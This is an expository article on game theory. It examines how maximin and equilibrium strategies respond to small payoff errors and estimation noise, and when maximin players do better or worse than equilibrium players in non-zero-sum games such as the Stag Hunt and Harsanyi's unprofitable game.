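Most people who face a payoff matrix know something about how likely the columns are, even if they cannot give exact probabilities. Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that such a player should list the sets of probabilities that seem reasonable and treat each set as a column. I. J. Good had made a similar suggestion in 1950 and then applied the maximin rule to the result. In the original matrix, suppose the player is sure only that column 1 has a probability of at most 0.9. The lowest expected payoff is then 10 for row 1 and 1 for row 2, so the player chooses row 1. The low payoff now counts only in proportion to how likely it could reasonably be. Luce and Raiffa approve of the spirit of the proposal but ask how a player is to decide which probabilities to include, and why some of those included should not count for more than others.

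Hodges and Lehmann suggested a compromise in 1952 for a player who has a best guess about the probabilities but does not fully trust it. The player finds the best possible guarantee, decides how much of it to give up, and then picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the best guess among those that keep the reduced guarantee. Suppose the best guess is that the two columns are equally likely and the player is willing to lower the guarantee from 1 to 0.9. The best strategy is to choose row 1 with probability 0.1, which has an expected payoff of 0.9 against column 1 and 10.9 against column 2. Its expected payoff under the best guess is 5.9, compared with 1 for row 2 alone.

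## How small changes in the payoffs change the chosen action

If the 1s in the matrix with rows (0, 100) and (1, 1) are estimates, the true figure could be 0.9 or −0.1, and at −0.1 the maximin rule would select the first row instead of the second. Errors in the payoffs never change the amount the row player can guarantee by more than the largest error, but they can completely change the strategy that guarantees it.

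### Bounds on the guarantee

Suppose matrices A and B have the same rows and columns, and each entry of B is within d of the corresponding entry of A.

1. Take any mix p and any column. The expected payoff of p against that column differs between A and B by at most d, because the difference is a weighted average of differences between entries.
2. The guarantee of p is its lowest expected payoff over the columns, so it also differs by at most d.
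3. Let p be optimal for A, and write v(A) and v(B) for the two values. By step 2, p guarantees at least v(A) − d in B, so v(B) ≥ v(A) − d. Exchanging the matrices gives v(A) ≥ v(B) − d, so the values differ by at most d.
4. In B, p therefore guarantees at least v(A) − d, which is at least v(B) − 2d.

The same steps work for single rows. If no payoff changes by more than d, the pure security level changes by at most d, and the old maximin row still guarantees at least the new level minus 2d.

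If each payoff can be off by up to d, the loss can reach 2d. For example, if both rows appear to pay 1 everywhere, the row player may choose row 1 when the true payoffs are 1 − d in row 1 and 1 + d in row 2. The loss is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors, so errors in the same direction do less harm. If every entry is too high by the same amount, the choice is still optimal.

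These bounds involve only the row player's own payoffs, because a guarantee covers every column. A player who counts on the opponent choosing a best response is also exposed to errors in the opponent's payoffs. Suppose the row player gets 10 if the opponent goes left and 0 if the opponent goes right, and the opponent seems to prefer left by 0.01. An error of 0.02 in the opponent's payoffs can then reduce the row player's payoff from 10 to 0. *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-Payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that, in long games played on graphs, a strategy's worst-case value is robust to small errors in the payoffs when the game is zero-sum, but not when the player relies on the opponent's own interests.

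### Where the choice jumps

Replacing the 1s in the matrix above with a small number e gives the rows (0, 100) and (e, e), whose minima are 0 and e. The rule selects row 1 if e is −0.001 and row 2 if e is 0.001. This switch raises the guaranteed payoff from 0 to 0.001 but lowers the payoff against column 2 from 100 to 0.001. The switch is just as abrupt when randomising is allowed, since the optimal mix puts all its probability on row 1 when e is negative and on row 2 when e is positive.

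Any rule that picks a single row has to switch abruptly somewhere as the payoffs change. A player who maximises expected payoff switches where the two rows have equal expected payoffs, which include the 100 weighted by its probability. A maximin player switches where the rows have equal payoffs in column 1, however high row 1's payoff is in column 2.

Mixed strategies can jump even when both players randomise. Compare these two matrices, where e is positive.

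| | Left | Right | | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 + e | 1 | | 1 + 2e | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 + 2e | | 1 | 1 + e |

The formula for two-by-two games gives row 1 a probability of 2e/3e = 2/3 in the left matrix and e/3e = 1/3 in the right one. These probabilities differ by 1/3 however small e is, although corresponding entries of the matrices differ by at most e. Both games have the value 1 + 2e/3. A player who uses the 2/3 mix in the right-hand matrix guarantees only 1 + e/3, so the mistake lowers the guaranteed payoff by e/3, well below the bound of 2e.

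For a matrix with two rows, each column's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability of row 1. The guaranteed payoff at each probability is the height of the lowest line. If the graph of this guarantee has a pointed top, a small change in the payoffs moves the top a little. If the top is flat, every point on it is optimal, and even a slight tilt moves the highest point to one end. In both examples, the graph is flat along its whole length at e = 0.

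When the best mix lies where two payoff lines cross, the slopes of the lines determine how far it moves. In the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), the slopes are 2 and −2. Adding 0.1 to both payoffs in one column moves the probability at which the lines cross by 0.1 divided by the difference between the slopes, which is 0.025. In the left-hand matrix above, the slopes are e and −2e, so adding e to both payoffs in one column moves that probability by 1/3.

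The top can be flat even when the payoffs are not nearly equal. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example where the value is always 0.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | t | −1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | −t | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When t = 0, the row player can mix the first two rows and expect 0 against columns 1 and 2. The expected payoff against columns 3 and 4 is at least 0 if row 1 has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so every mix in that range is optimal. When t is positive, a player who uses only the first two rows expects a small loss against column 1, and this loss is smallest when row 1 has probability 2/3. Adding a small amount of row 3 makes up the loss, and the unique optimal mix is (2, 1, t, 0) divided by 3 + t. When t is negative, the first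 two rows swap roles, as do the last two, so the probability of row 1 drops to about 1/3. Changing t from −0.001 to 0.001 therefore doubles the weight on row 1, in a matrix whose other payoffs range from −2 to 2.

### When the optimal mix is unique

The row player's linear program extends this picture to any number of rows. It always has a solution at a corner of the region the constraints allow. A corner that uses k rows has k + 1 unknowns, the k probabilities and the guarantee u, so k + 1 equations are needed to determine them. One equation makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the other k come from columns that give the row player exactly u. The corner therefore solves a k-by-k part of the matrix. Lloyd Shapley and R. N. Snow proved in 1950 that the optimal mixes are exactly the weighted averages of these corner solutions, as *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) sets out.

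Solving the equations expresses each probability as a ratio of polynomials in the payoffs, which varies smoothly while the same square part determines the solution. Three conditions keep it in place:

- every row in use keeps a positive probability,
- every unused column still gives the row player more than u,
- every unused row still earns less than u against the column player's mix.

If all three conditions hold by some margin, a small enough error in the payoffs cannot make any of them fail. *Fairness in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback* (2026) derives such an error limit for a learner who has only an estimated matrix. If one condition only barely holds, a tiny change in the payoffs can bring a new action into the mix. The new action's weight may start near zero, as row 3's does in Zhou's example, or the whole mix may change abruptly.

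*Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games* (Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust, a 1949 RAND paper published in an edited book in 1950) showed that every optimal mix of a slightly changed matrix lies close to some optimal mix of the original. The optimal mix can therefore jump only if the original matrix has more than one. In that case, the direction of the change determines which of them the new mix is near. The result gives no bound on how small the change must be. In the matrix with entries 1 + e and 1 + 2e, the optimal mix is unique, but changes must be much smaller than e to leave it roughly where it is.

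They also proved that matrices in which both players have a unique optimal strategy are typical. An arbitrarily small change can turn any matrix into one of these, and a matrix that is already one remains so after every sufficiently small change. The second property can fail if only one player's optimal strategy is unique. In von Stengel's game with rows (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), the row player's only optimal strategy is to play each row with probability 1/2, but the column player has many optimal strategies. Lowering both entries of the left column by e makes left the column player's only optimal strategy, and the row player can then give row 1 any probability from (1 − e)/2 to (1 + e)/2.

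Ties, where a player has several optimal strategies, are common in small matrices whose payoffs take only a few values, such as win and lose. Zhou proves that when entries are drawn independently from a distribution, both players have unique optimal strategies with probability 1 if and only if no single value has positive probability. If a fair coin sets each entry of a two-by-two matrix to 1 or −1, 14 of the 16 matrices produce a tie, and the other two are versions of matching pennies. In large matrices filled this way, the probability of a tie falls exponentially with size.

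Harlan Mills found a formula in 1956 for how fast the value changes as the payoffs change. Suppose we add e times a matrix C to the payoffs and increase e from 0. The value initially changes at a rate equal to the value of the game C when each player may use only strategies that were optimal before the change (Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona, 2024, *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game*). For example, if all payoffs in a two-by-two game are 1, every strategy is optimal. Adding e and 2e on the diagonal then raises the value at a rate of 2/3, which is the value of the game with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2).

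When both players have unique optimal mixes, small changes in the payoffs change the value by approximately the average of those changes, weighted by how often each cell occurs. In the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), the cell that pays 3 occurs with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so an error of 0.1 there changes the value by about 0.0125. Each cell in row 2 occurs with probability 3/8, so the same error there changes the value by about three times as much. A player with a limited budget for measuring payoffs should spend more of it on the cells in row 2, and little on cells that optimal play never reaches.

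A fixed mix can lose more than these rates suggest. Chatterjee, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024), in *Value-Positivity for Matrix Games*, consider the rows (1 + e, −1 − 3e) and (−1, 1 + 2e). At e = 0 the game has value 0 and a fair coin is the only optimal mix. For positive e the value rises slightly, to e²/(2 + 3e), but the fair coin guarantees only −e/2. When e = 0.1, the value is about 0.004 and the coin guarantees −0.05. No fixed mix guarantees 0 for all small positive e, so a player who wants to keep the original value has to know e and adjust the mix.

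### Payoffs that are only estimates

Realistic errors in estimated payoffs can change which actions belong in the optimal mix, though some actions stay in it almost every time. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) solves a trading card game whose payoffs are estimated win rates between 14 decks. For pairings with about 100 recorded games, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The paper solved the game another 10,000 times, each time drawing every win rate at random from its margin of error. The optimal mix used exactly the original set of decks in only 2.1% of the runs. Yet each of three decks appeared in more than 96% of them, and the most popular deck, which the original solution leaves out, had no weight in 77.9%. The data support including those three decks much better than they support any exact list of probabilities.

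More data reduce d, the largest error in any entry, slowly. Suppose a 14-by-14 matrix has payoffs between 0 and 1. By a standard probability bound, about 1,800 independent trials for each of the 196 entries are enough for every estimate to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability. The optimal mix for the estimated matrix then guarantees an expected payoff within 0.1 of the true matrix's value. Guaranteeing a payoff within 0.02 takes about 45,000 trials per entry. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) uses the same kind of argument for simulated payoffs, using the accuracy of the entries to limit what either player could gain by switching strategies.

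Estimation also biases the pure rule, because the lowest estimate in a row is often too low. Suppose row 1 really pays 1 in each of ten columns, row 2 pays 0.9 in one column and 2 in the others, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate is then about 0.85 on average in row 1 and about 0.9 in row 2. The rule selects row 2 more than half the time, although row 2 has the lower true minimum.

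Small changes in the payoffs can greatly change the optimal mix but only slightly change the guaranteed payoff, so a learner should be judged by payoffs. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses the duality gap, which is the most the row player could earn against the column player's current mix, minus the least the row player's current mix could earn against any column strategy. The gap is zero exactly when both mixes are optimal. If both players use mixes that are optimal for a matrix whose entries are off by at most d, the gap is at most 2d, so the two players' combined loss stays within the bound that step 4 gives for one player.

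In repeated play, even a small loss adds up. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) points out that a player who solves an estimated matrix and keeps playing the solution can repeat the same error every round. Its algorithm periodically re-estimates the matrix and works with a region of near-optimal strategies large enough to contain all the truly optimal ones.

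A player can report a region of mixes instead of a single mix. If each payoff estimate is off by at most d, the mixes whose estimated guarantee is within 2d of the estimated value include every truly optimal mix. With estimated rows (0, 100) and (1, 1) and d = 1, every mix qualifies, so the estimates do not settle the choice. However, the true guarantee of a mix from the edge of the region may be 4d below the true value, while that of the estimated optimum is at most 2d below it.

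The set of mixes that guarantee at least a given payoff is harder to describe than a single mix. Zhang and Morsky (2024), in *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control*, study a version of matching pennies in which one player can guarantee 1/8 by choosing the first action with probability 3/8, and at least 0 with any probability from 1/3 to 2/5. With two actions the set is an interval, but with many it can have a very large number of corners. Zhang and Morsky recommend leaving it as linear constraints and optimising something else within them. The set can be summarised by the lowest and highest probability it allows for each action, which takes only two linear programs per action.

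The player can break near-ties in the guarantee by a second criterion, as Hodges and Lehmann's compromise does with a best guess about how likely each column is. With the rows (0, 100) and (e, e), suppose the player will give up 0.5 of the guarantee for a higher payoff against column 2. If the player must choose a single row, the choice still jumps from row 1 to row 2, but at e = 0.5 instead of e = 0. If the player may randomise, the probability of row 1 stays at 1 until e reaches 0.5 and then falls gradually as 0.5/e, so it is 1/2 when e = 1. The player has to choose both the allowance and the criterion, and with a poor best guess can give up the whole allowance and gain nothing.

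Another criterion favours even mixes by subtracting a penalty from the guarantee, usually μ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities, where μ sets the penalty's strength. In the matrix with entries 1 + e and 1 + 2e, the player then chooses row 1 with probability 1/2 + e/(2μ), as long as this is below 2/3. With e = 0.001 and μ = 0.1, the probability is 0.505 in this matrix and 0.495 in the other, instead of 2/3 and 1/3. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) proves a general version for symmetric games, where penalising both players keeps the change in the equilibrium in proportion to the change in the payoffs.

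The penalty lowers the guarantee by at most μ/4 when there are two rows, and by less than μ/2 for any number of rows. A weak penalty on the row player alone can leave the guarantee unchanged. In the same matrix, any μ below 3e restores the original probability of exactly 2/3, but the jump also returns. *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (2025) compares penalties on one player and on both as ways of computing equilibria, where the aim is to get close to the original solution. When the payoffs are estimates, accepting some distance from that solution makes the choice more stable.

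The player can also build the uncertainty into the matrix. The simplest way is to replace each estimate with the lowest value it could plausibly have. Solving the new matrix gives the mix with the best guarantee over all the plausible payoffs. If every entry has the same margin of error, this subtracts a constant from the whole matrix and leaves the chosen mix unchanged, but differing margins can change the choice. For example, if a matrix has rows (0, 100) and (1, 1), and row 1 is accurate to 0.1 but row 2 only to 2, the rows become (−0.1, 99.9) and (−1, −1), and the choice switches from row 2 to row 1.

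This method assumes that every error is as bad as possible at once. If a player mixes four rows equally, independent errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the expected payoff is half that of a single entry. The lower limits don't account for this. They also make rarely tried actions look bad, so the player never collects the data that would correct the estimate. The algorithm in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* instead fills in unknown entries optimistically.

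A less extreme method treats the payoffs as random and maximises a level that the payoff reaches with at least a chosen probability. In an example from *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026), player 1's payoffs depend on a state with two equally likely values. Accepting more risk raises the level but lowers the probability of reaching it. When the accepted risk passes 0.5, the opponent's equilibrium strategy changes form and player 1's payoffs follow a different pattern, so a small change in risk tolerance alone can alter the solution.

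## Opponents whose interests are not directly opposed

The maximin rule uses only a player's own payoffs, so the row player's security level is the same whether the column player is hostile, indifferent or friendly. But a friendly column player is much less likely to bring about the worst case.

In a game that is not zero-sum, each cell of the matrix holds two payoffs, the row player's first and the column player's second. Let E₁(p, q) and E₂(p, q) be the two players' expected payoffs when the row player uses mix p and the column player uses mix q. Their security levels are

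v₁ = max over p of min over q of E₁(p, q),

v₂ = max over q of min over p of E₂(p, q).

To find v₁, we can replace the column player's payoffs with the negatives of the row player's and solve the resulting zero-sum game. The solution also gives the column player's minimax strategy, which would keep the row player's expected payoff from exceeding v₁, though the column player may have no reason to use it in the original game.

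### Equilibrium payoffs and security levels

Every Nash equilibrium pays each player at least their security level. Let (p*, q*) be an equilibrium.

1. A maximin strategy earns the row player at least v₁ against every strategy, so it earns at least v₁ against q*.
2. Since p* is a best response to q*, it earns at least as much against q* as the maximin strategy does.
3. The equilibrium therefore pays the row player at least v₁, and the same argument gives the column player at least v₂.

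The result assumes that both players use strategies from the same equilibrium. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different places.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Top with left and bottom with right are both equilibria. If each player aims for the equilibrium they prefer, they end up at top and right, and both get 0. A row player who chooses top with probability 1/3 instead expects 2/3 whatever the column player does, and the column player has a similar mix. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, give a larger game with two equilibria. Maximin guarantees each player 2 in that game, while players who each pick at random between their two equilibrium actions average 1.75.

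### The Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken

The table shows three standard games in which each player chooses between two actions, A and B.

| Game | Both choose A | Row player A, column player B | Row player B, column player A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (A: stay silent, B: confess) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt (A: hunt the stag, B: catch a hare) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
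| Chicken (A: swerve, B: drive straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest payoff from staying silent is 0 and the lowest from confessing is 1, so the maximin rule selects confessing. Confessing also gives a higher payoff than silence whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess. Two maximin players get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stayed silent. Two players who choose best responses also get 1 each.

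The rule does less well in the Stag Hunt. Hunting the stag pays 4 with a partner and 1 alone, while catching a hare pays at least 2. Two maximin players therefore catch hares and get 2 each. This is an equilibrium, but so is hunting the stag together, which pays each player twice as much. A player who thinks the other is more likely than not to hunt the stag gets a higher expected payoff by joining in. Maximin leaves this out because it doesn't depend on the other player's payoffs, which are also highest when both hunt the stag.

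In Chicken, the rule selects swerving, which guarantees at least 1, over driving straight, which may give 0. If both players swerve they get 2 each, but this is not an equilibrium, since either would get 4 by driving straight. Both still do better than in the game's mixed equilibrium, where each drives straight with probability 2/3 and expects 4/3. The minimax strategy, by contrast, is to drive straight, because it holds the other player to at most 1. If both players do this, they crash and get 0.

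### Threats that no rational opponent would carry out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern described a player's security level as what the player can get even if the opponent is "guided by the desire to inflict a loss". In a game that is not zero-sum, inflicting that loss may also hurt the opponent.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row player's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5, 2 | 6, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
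| Row 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 2 | 3, 0 | 3 |

The maximin rule selects row 2, and mixing doesn't help, since any chance of playing row 1 lowers the expected payoff against column 3. But column 3 gives the column player 0, their lowest possible payoff, in both rows, so they will never choose it if they care only about their own payoff. In the other two columns, row 1 gives the row player 5 or 6 and row 2 gives 4, so row 1 is better whichever of them the column player chooses.

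Column 3 is an empty threat. The column player could use it to punish row 1, but only by giving up a payoff of at least 1. A maximin player treats the threat as real and gets 4, when row 1 would have given 5 or 6 against this opponent. Choosing row 2 makes sense only if column 3 is fairly likely. If the column player would otherwise choose column 1, row 2 has the higher expected payoff only when the probability of column 3 is above 1/4.

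This cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Suppose some other strategy pays the column player more than column 3 in every row.

1. The column player's gains are the row player's losses, so that other strategy gives the row player less than column 3 does in every row, and therefore against every mix of rows.
2. Column 3 is then never the worst case for any of the row player's strategies.
3. Deleting it leaves the guarantee of every strategy unchanged, so the security level and the maximin strategies stay the same.

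In a zero-sum game, the maximin rule already ignores columns that a rational opponent would never use. In other games, the row player has to look at the opponent's payoffs to find those columns.

### Unprofitable games

In some games equilibrium itself looks like a poor choice, despite the arguments above. The game theorist John Harsanyi discussed an example in 1964 in which the row player's payoffs are those of the two-row matrix from the earlier sections.

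| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

The only equilibrium is mixed. If the row player chooses row 1 with probability p, the column player's expected payoff is 4 − 3p from left and 2p from right. These are equal at p = 4/5, where both are 8/5. The column player chooses left half the time, which gives the row player an expected payoff of 3/2 from either row.

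The row player's maximin strategy, choosing row 1 with probability 1/4, guarantees 3/2. The column player's maximin strategy, choosing left with probability 2/5, guarantees 8/5. Equilibrium therefore gives each player their security level, and they get the same payoffs if both play maximin. Game theorists call a game unprofitable when equilibrium gives each player no more than their security level.

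The equilibrium strategies do not guarantee these payoffs, as the expected payoffs show.

| Strategy | Against left (or row 1) | Against right (or row 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Row player, equilibrium | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Row player, maximin | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Column player, equilibrium | 1.5 | 2 |
| Column player, maximin | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The row player's equilibrium strategy gives them only 0.4 if the column player chooses right. The column player risks much less, since their equilibrium strategy always gives them at least 1.5.

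As in a zero-sum game, the column player's mix in a mixed equilibrium has to make the two rows equally good for the row player. The payoffs coincide because here that is also the mix a hostile column player would use to hold the row player to 1.5. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, in any two-player game, an equilibrium gives a player exactly their security level if and only if the opponent's equilibrium strategy is a minimax strategy against them. Chicken's mixed equilibrium doesn't meet this condition, and its payoff is 4/3 while the security level is 1.

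In *The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games*, Holler (1990) worked out when games with two actions for each player are unprofitable. In *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies*, Pruzhansky (2011) extended the analysis to games with any number of players in which the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, and found necessary and sufficient conditions for maximin and equilibrium strategies to give the same payoff.

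Several leading game theorists preferred maximin in such games. Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, proposed rationality postulates meant to give every game a definite solution. In unprofitable games, the solution was for players to use their maximin strategies. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, discussed a similar game and did not know what to recommend, but thought maximin seemed preferable. Aumann (1985) was more definite in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, where he found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

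The argument for the maximin strategy is simple in Harsanyi's game. If the column player uses the equilibrium mix, every strategy earns the row player 1.5, so the maximin strategy loses nothing. If the column player does anything else, the maximin strategy still earns 1.5, while the equilibrium strategy could earn as little as 0.4 or as much as 2.6. A row player who cannot predict what the column player will do has no obvious reason to take that gamble.

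One reply is that the pair of maximin strategies is not an equilibrium. If the row player uses the maximin strategy, the column player can choose left and get 3.25, more than the 1.6 they can guarantee. If the column player uses theirs, the row player gets 1.6 from row 2 instead of 1.5. If both switch, they end up at row 2 and left, which gives the row player only 1. Harsanyi's recommendation therefore fails Luce and Raiffa's test that knowing a theory should not give a player a reason to depart from it. However, the maximin strategy guarantees the row player 1.5 whether or not the column player follows the theory, so the row player can use it without believing that it is the solution for both.

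In a later paper on correlated strategies, Aumann gave equilibrium a more limited defence, writing that it makes sense if each player knows, for some specified reason, which strategies the others are using. But in Harsanyi's game this knowledge does not help the row player choose a strategy, since they all earn the same against the equilibrium mix.

A player can compare the maximin and equilibrium strategies by their expected payoffs, given the player's beliefs about the opponent. Pruzhansky (2013) argues in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* that this comparison may favour maximin more often than equilibrium, but it doesn't in Harsanyi's game. The row player's maximin strategy has the higher expected payoff when they think right is more likely than left, which is half of the possible beliefs. The column player's maximin strategy does better only when they think row 1 has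 a probability above 4/5.

The most damaging reply is that an extra action can easily remove the maximin strategies. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) adds an action called "trick" to a game like Harsanyi's. A player who chooses it gets 0, and an opponent who plays one of the original actions against it loses a tiny amount. Adding "trick" to Harsanyi's game, with a loss of 0.01, gives this matrix.

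| | Left | Right | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 2 | −0.01, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 0 | −0.01, 0 |
| Trick | 0, −0.01 | 0, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

The maximin strategy is now to play trick, which guarantees 0, because any chance of playing row 1 or row 2 risks a small loss. Two maximin players therefore each get 0. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, since a player who switches from it to trick gets 0 instead of 1.5 or 1.6. So if maximin was reasonable in the original game, a player needs some other principle here to avoid giving up that payoff. If both players choose trick, neither gains by switching. That pair is therefore also an equilibrium, and the threat to play trick is not completely empty.

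### When two maximin players do better than equilibrium

In Harsanyi's game, two maximin players do as well as two equilibrium players. Hargreaves Heap and Seven asked whether maximin players can do better. They were interested in people who see every interaction as zero-sum and so might always use the maximin rule. According to an old argument, which they trace to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, such people should do worse than those who maximise their own payoffs, and should eventually die out or change.

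One of their counterexamples gives both players the same three actions. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

| | x | y | z | Row player's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 | 1 |
| y | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 | 3 |
| z | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 | 4 |

The maximin choice is z, and two maximin players get 6 each. The only pure equilibrium is for both to choose y, which gives them 5 each. Best responses lead away from the better outcome, because the best response to z is x, the best response to x is y, and y is the best response to itself.

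When the two kinds of player meet, the maximin player gets 4 and the equilibrium player gets 3. Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude that maximin does better if both kinds are equally likely to meet their own kind. But if players meet at random and we treat the ranks as utilities, a maximin player expects 4 + 2m and an equilibrium player 5 − 2m, where m is the share of maximin players. Maximin then does better only if m is above 1/4, so a few maximin players in a population of equilibrium players would do worse than everyone else.

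They also compare the maximin player, who gets 8, with someone who chooses x, the best response to z, and gets 7. This does not show that best responding is a mistake. The opponent benefits even more, but the best responder would have got only 6 by also choosing z.

#### Why a third action matters

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in a game with two actions for each player, a pair of maximin strategies can never give both players higher payoffs than every equilibrium does.

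1. Suppose a maximin pair did. Every equilibrium pays at least the security levels, so the maximin pair would pay both players more than their security levels.
2. The row player's mix must then earn more against one column than against the other. Call the column where it earns more left, so that its guarantee comes from right. In the same way, call the row against which the column player's mix earns more top.
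3. The row player uses top at least some of the time, or the column player would get only their security level. If bottom were better than top against right, moving a little probability from top to bottom would raise the row player's guarantee. So top is a best response to right, and similarly left is a best response to bottom.
4. Now consider top and left. If neither player gains by switching, this is an equilibrium, and it pays both at least as much as the maximin pair. If the row player gains by switching, bottom and left is an equilibrium and pays the row player at least as much as the maximin pair. If the column player gains, top and right is an equilibrium and pays the column player at least as much.

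Each case contradicts the assumption in step 1. A single extra action is enough to break the argument, as this game shows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

Without the middle column, the row player's maximin strategy is to play top with probability 3/4, the column player's is left, and each player gets 1.5. The middle column never pays the column player more than left does, so a rational opponent has little reason to use it. But it pays the row player more with bottom than with top, and including it lowers the maximin probability of top to 1/3. The row player's guarantee falls from 1.5 to 2/3, yet two maximin players now get 7/3 each, so guarding against an implausible threat makes both better off. In the only equilibrium, the players mix evenly between top and bottom and between left and right, and the row player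 gets 1.5 and the column player 2.

#### Conditions for strict dominance

Hargreaves Heap and Seven use column constants to find out when this can happen. Adding a constant to the row player's payoffs in one column, or to the column player's payoffs in one row, can change the maximin strategies and the payoffs they produce, but not the equilibria. For any equilibrium, constants can be chosen that leave its payoffs unchanged and make each player's payoff equal to that player's security level. Every maximin pair then gives each player at least as much as that equilibrium does.

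Making a maximin pair strictly better for both players takes more. Given an equilibrium and some other pair of strategies, suitable constants exist exactly when two conditions hold for each player:

- their strategy in the pair is a best response to some belief about what the opponent will do;
- there are bonuses, attached only to opponent's actions that this belief rules out, whose average is higher under the opponent's strategy in the pair than under the opponent's equilibrium strategy.

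No bonus affects the actions that are possible under the belief, so these actions determine the security level. The bonuses raise the payoff from the pair by more than they raise the equilibrium payoff. A suitable pair always exists if both players randomise in the equilibrium and at least one of them has three or more actions.

The same freedom can reverse the ranking. In the next game, which is symmetric, the table shows only the row player's payoffs.

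| | x | y | z | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| z | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and each gets 5.25 on average. The maximin choice is z, which guarantees 4 and gives each player 6 when both choose it. If each player's payoff rises by 1 whenever the opponent chooses y and falls by 1 whenever the opponent chooses z, the equilibrium still gives 5.25 and z still guarantees 4, but two players who choose z get only 5 each. So whether two players do better by both choosing z or by both playing the equilibrium depends on constants that do not affect their best responses.

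Hargreaves Heap and Seven also show that games in which a maximin pair gives both players a higher payoff than every equilibrium keep this property under small enough changes in the payoffs, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. Such games make up a positive share of all games of a given size exactly when both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. The opposite ranking is just as robust and can occur even when each player has only two actions.

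#### How often each does better

To see how common these rankings are, Hargreaves Heap and Seven listed every symmetric game with three actions in which each player ranks the nine outcomes without ties. There are 60,480 such games after removing relabelled copies, and 56,000 of them have at least one pure equilibrium. In 1.83% of these, both players do better at the maximin pair than at any pure equilibrium. In 54.25%, both players do better at some equilibrium than at the maximin pair.

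The second figure slightly overstates how well equilibrium does, because many of the games have several equilibria and the players may not reach the best one. Games with exactly one pure equilibrium avoid this problem. The maximin pair is the equilibrium in 72.72% of them, gives both players a higher payoff than the equilibrium in 3.86%, and gives both a lower payoff in 23.42%. Neither rule is better in every game, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude, but when the two differ, the equilibrium gives the higher payoffs about six times as often as maximin. The advantage of maximin is its guaranteed payoff, which is higher in all of the 27.28% of these games where the two differ.

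In one economic example, two rivals each divide a resource R between arms and production, and each takes a share of total output in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each spends R/2 on arms and ends up with R/2. The worst case for a player is a rival who spends everything on arms, and the best response is to spend about 0.41R. Two maximin players therefore spend less on arms, still split the output equally, and get about 0.59R each, more than in equilibrium.

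In another game, two firms choose how much to produce, and each has a limited capacity. The price is 20 minus total output, and each unit costs 8 to make. In equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If each has a capacity of 6, a maximin firm plans for its rival to produce 6 and makes only 3 units. Two such firms earn 18 each, because the lower output keeps the price up. If each has a capacity of 10, a maximin firm makes only 1 unit, and two of them earn 10 each. The rival's extra capacity doesn't change the equilibrium, but it worsens the worst case, so the maximin firm produces too little.

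### Optimin

In *One for all, all for one*, Ismail (2019) proposes the optimin criterion, which keeps the maximin rule's worst-case reasoning but considers fewer cases.

1. Take any pair of strategies and treat it as an agreement that neither player has to keep.
2. For each player who keeps the agreement, find the lowest payoff they could get if the opponent either keeps it too or switches to a strategy that pays the opponent strictly more. This is the value of the agreement to that player.
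3. Select the agreements for which no other agreement has a higher value for one player without a lower value for the other.

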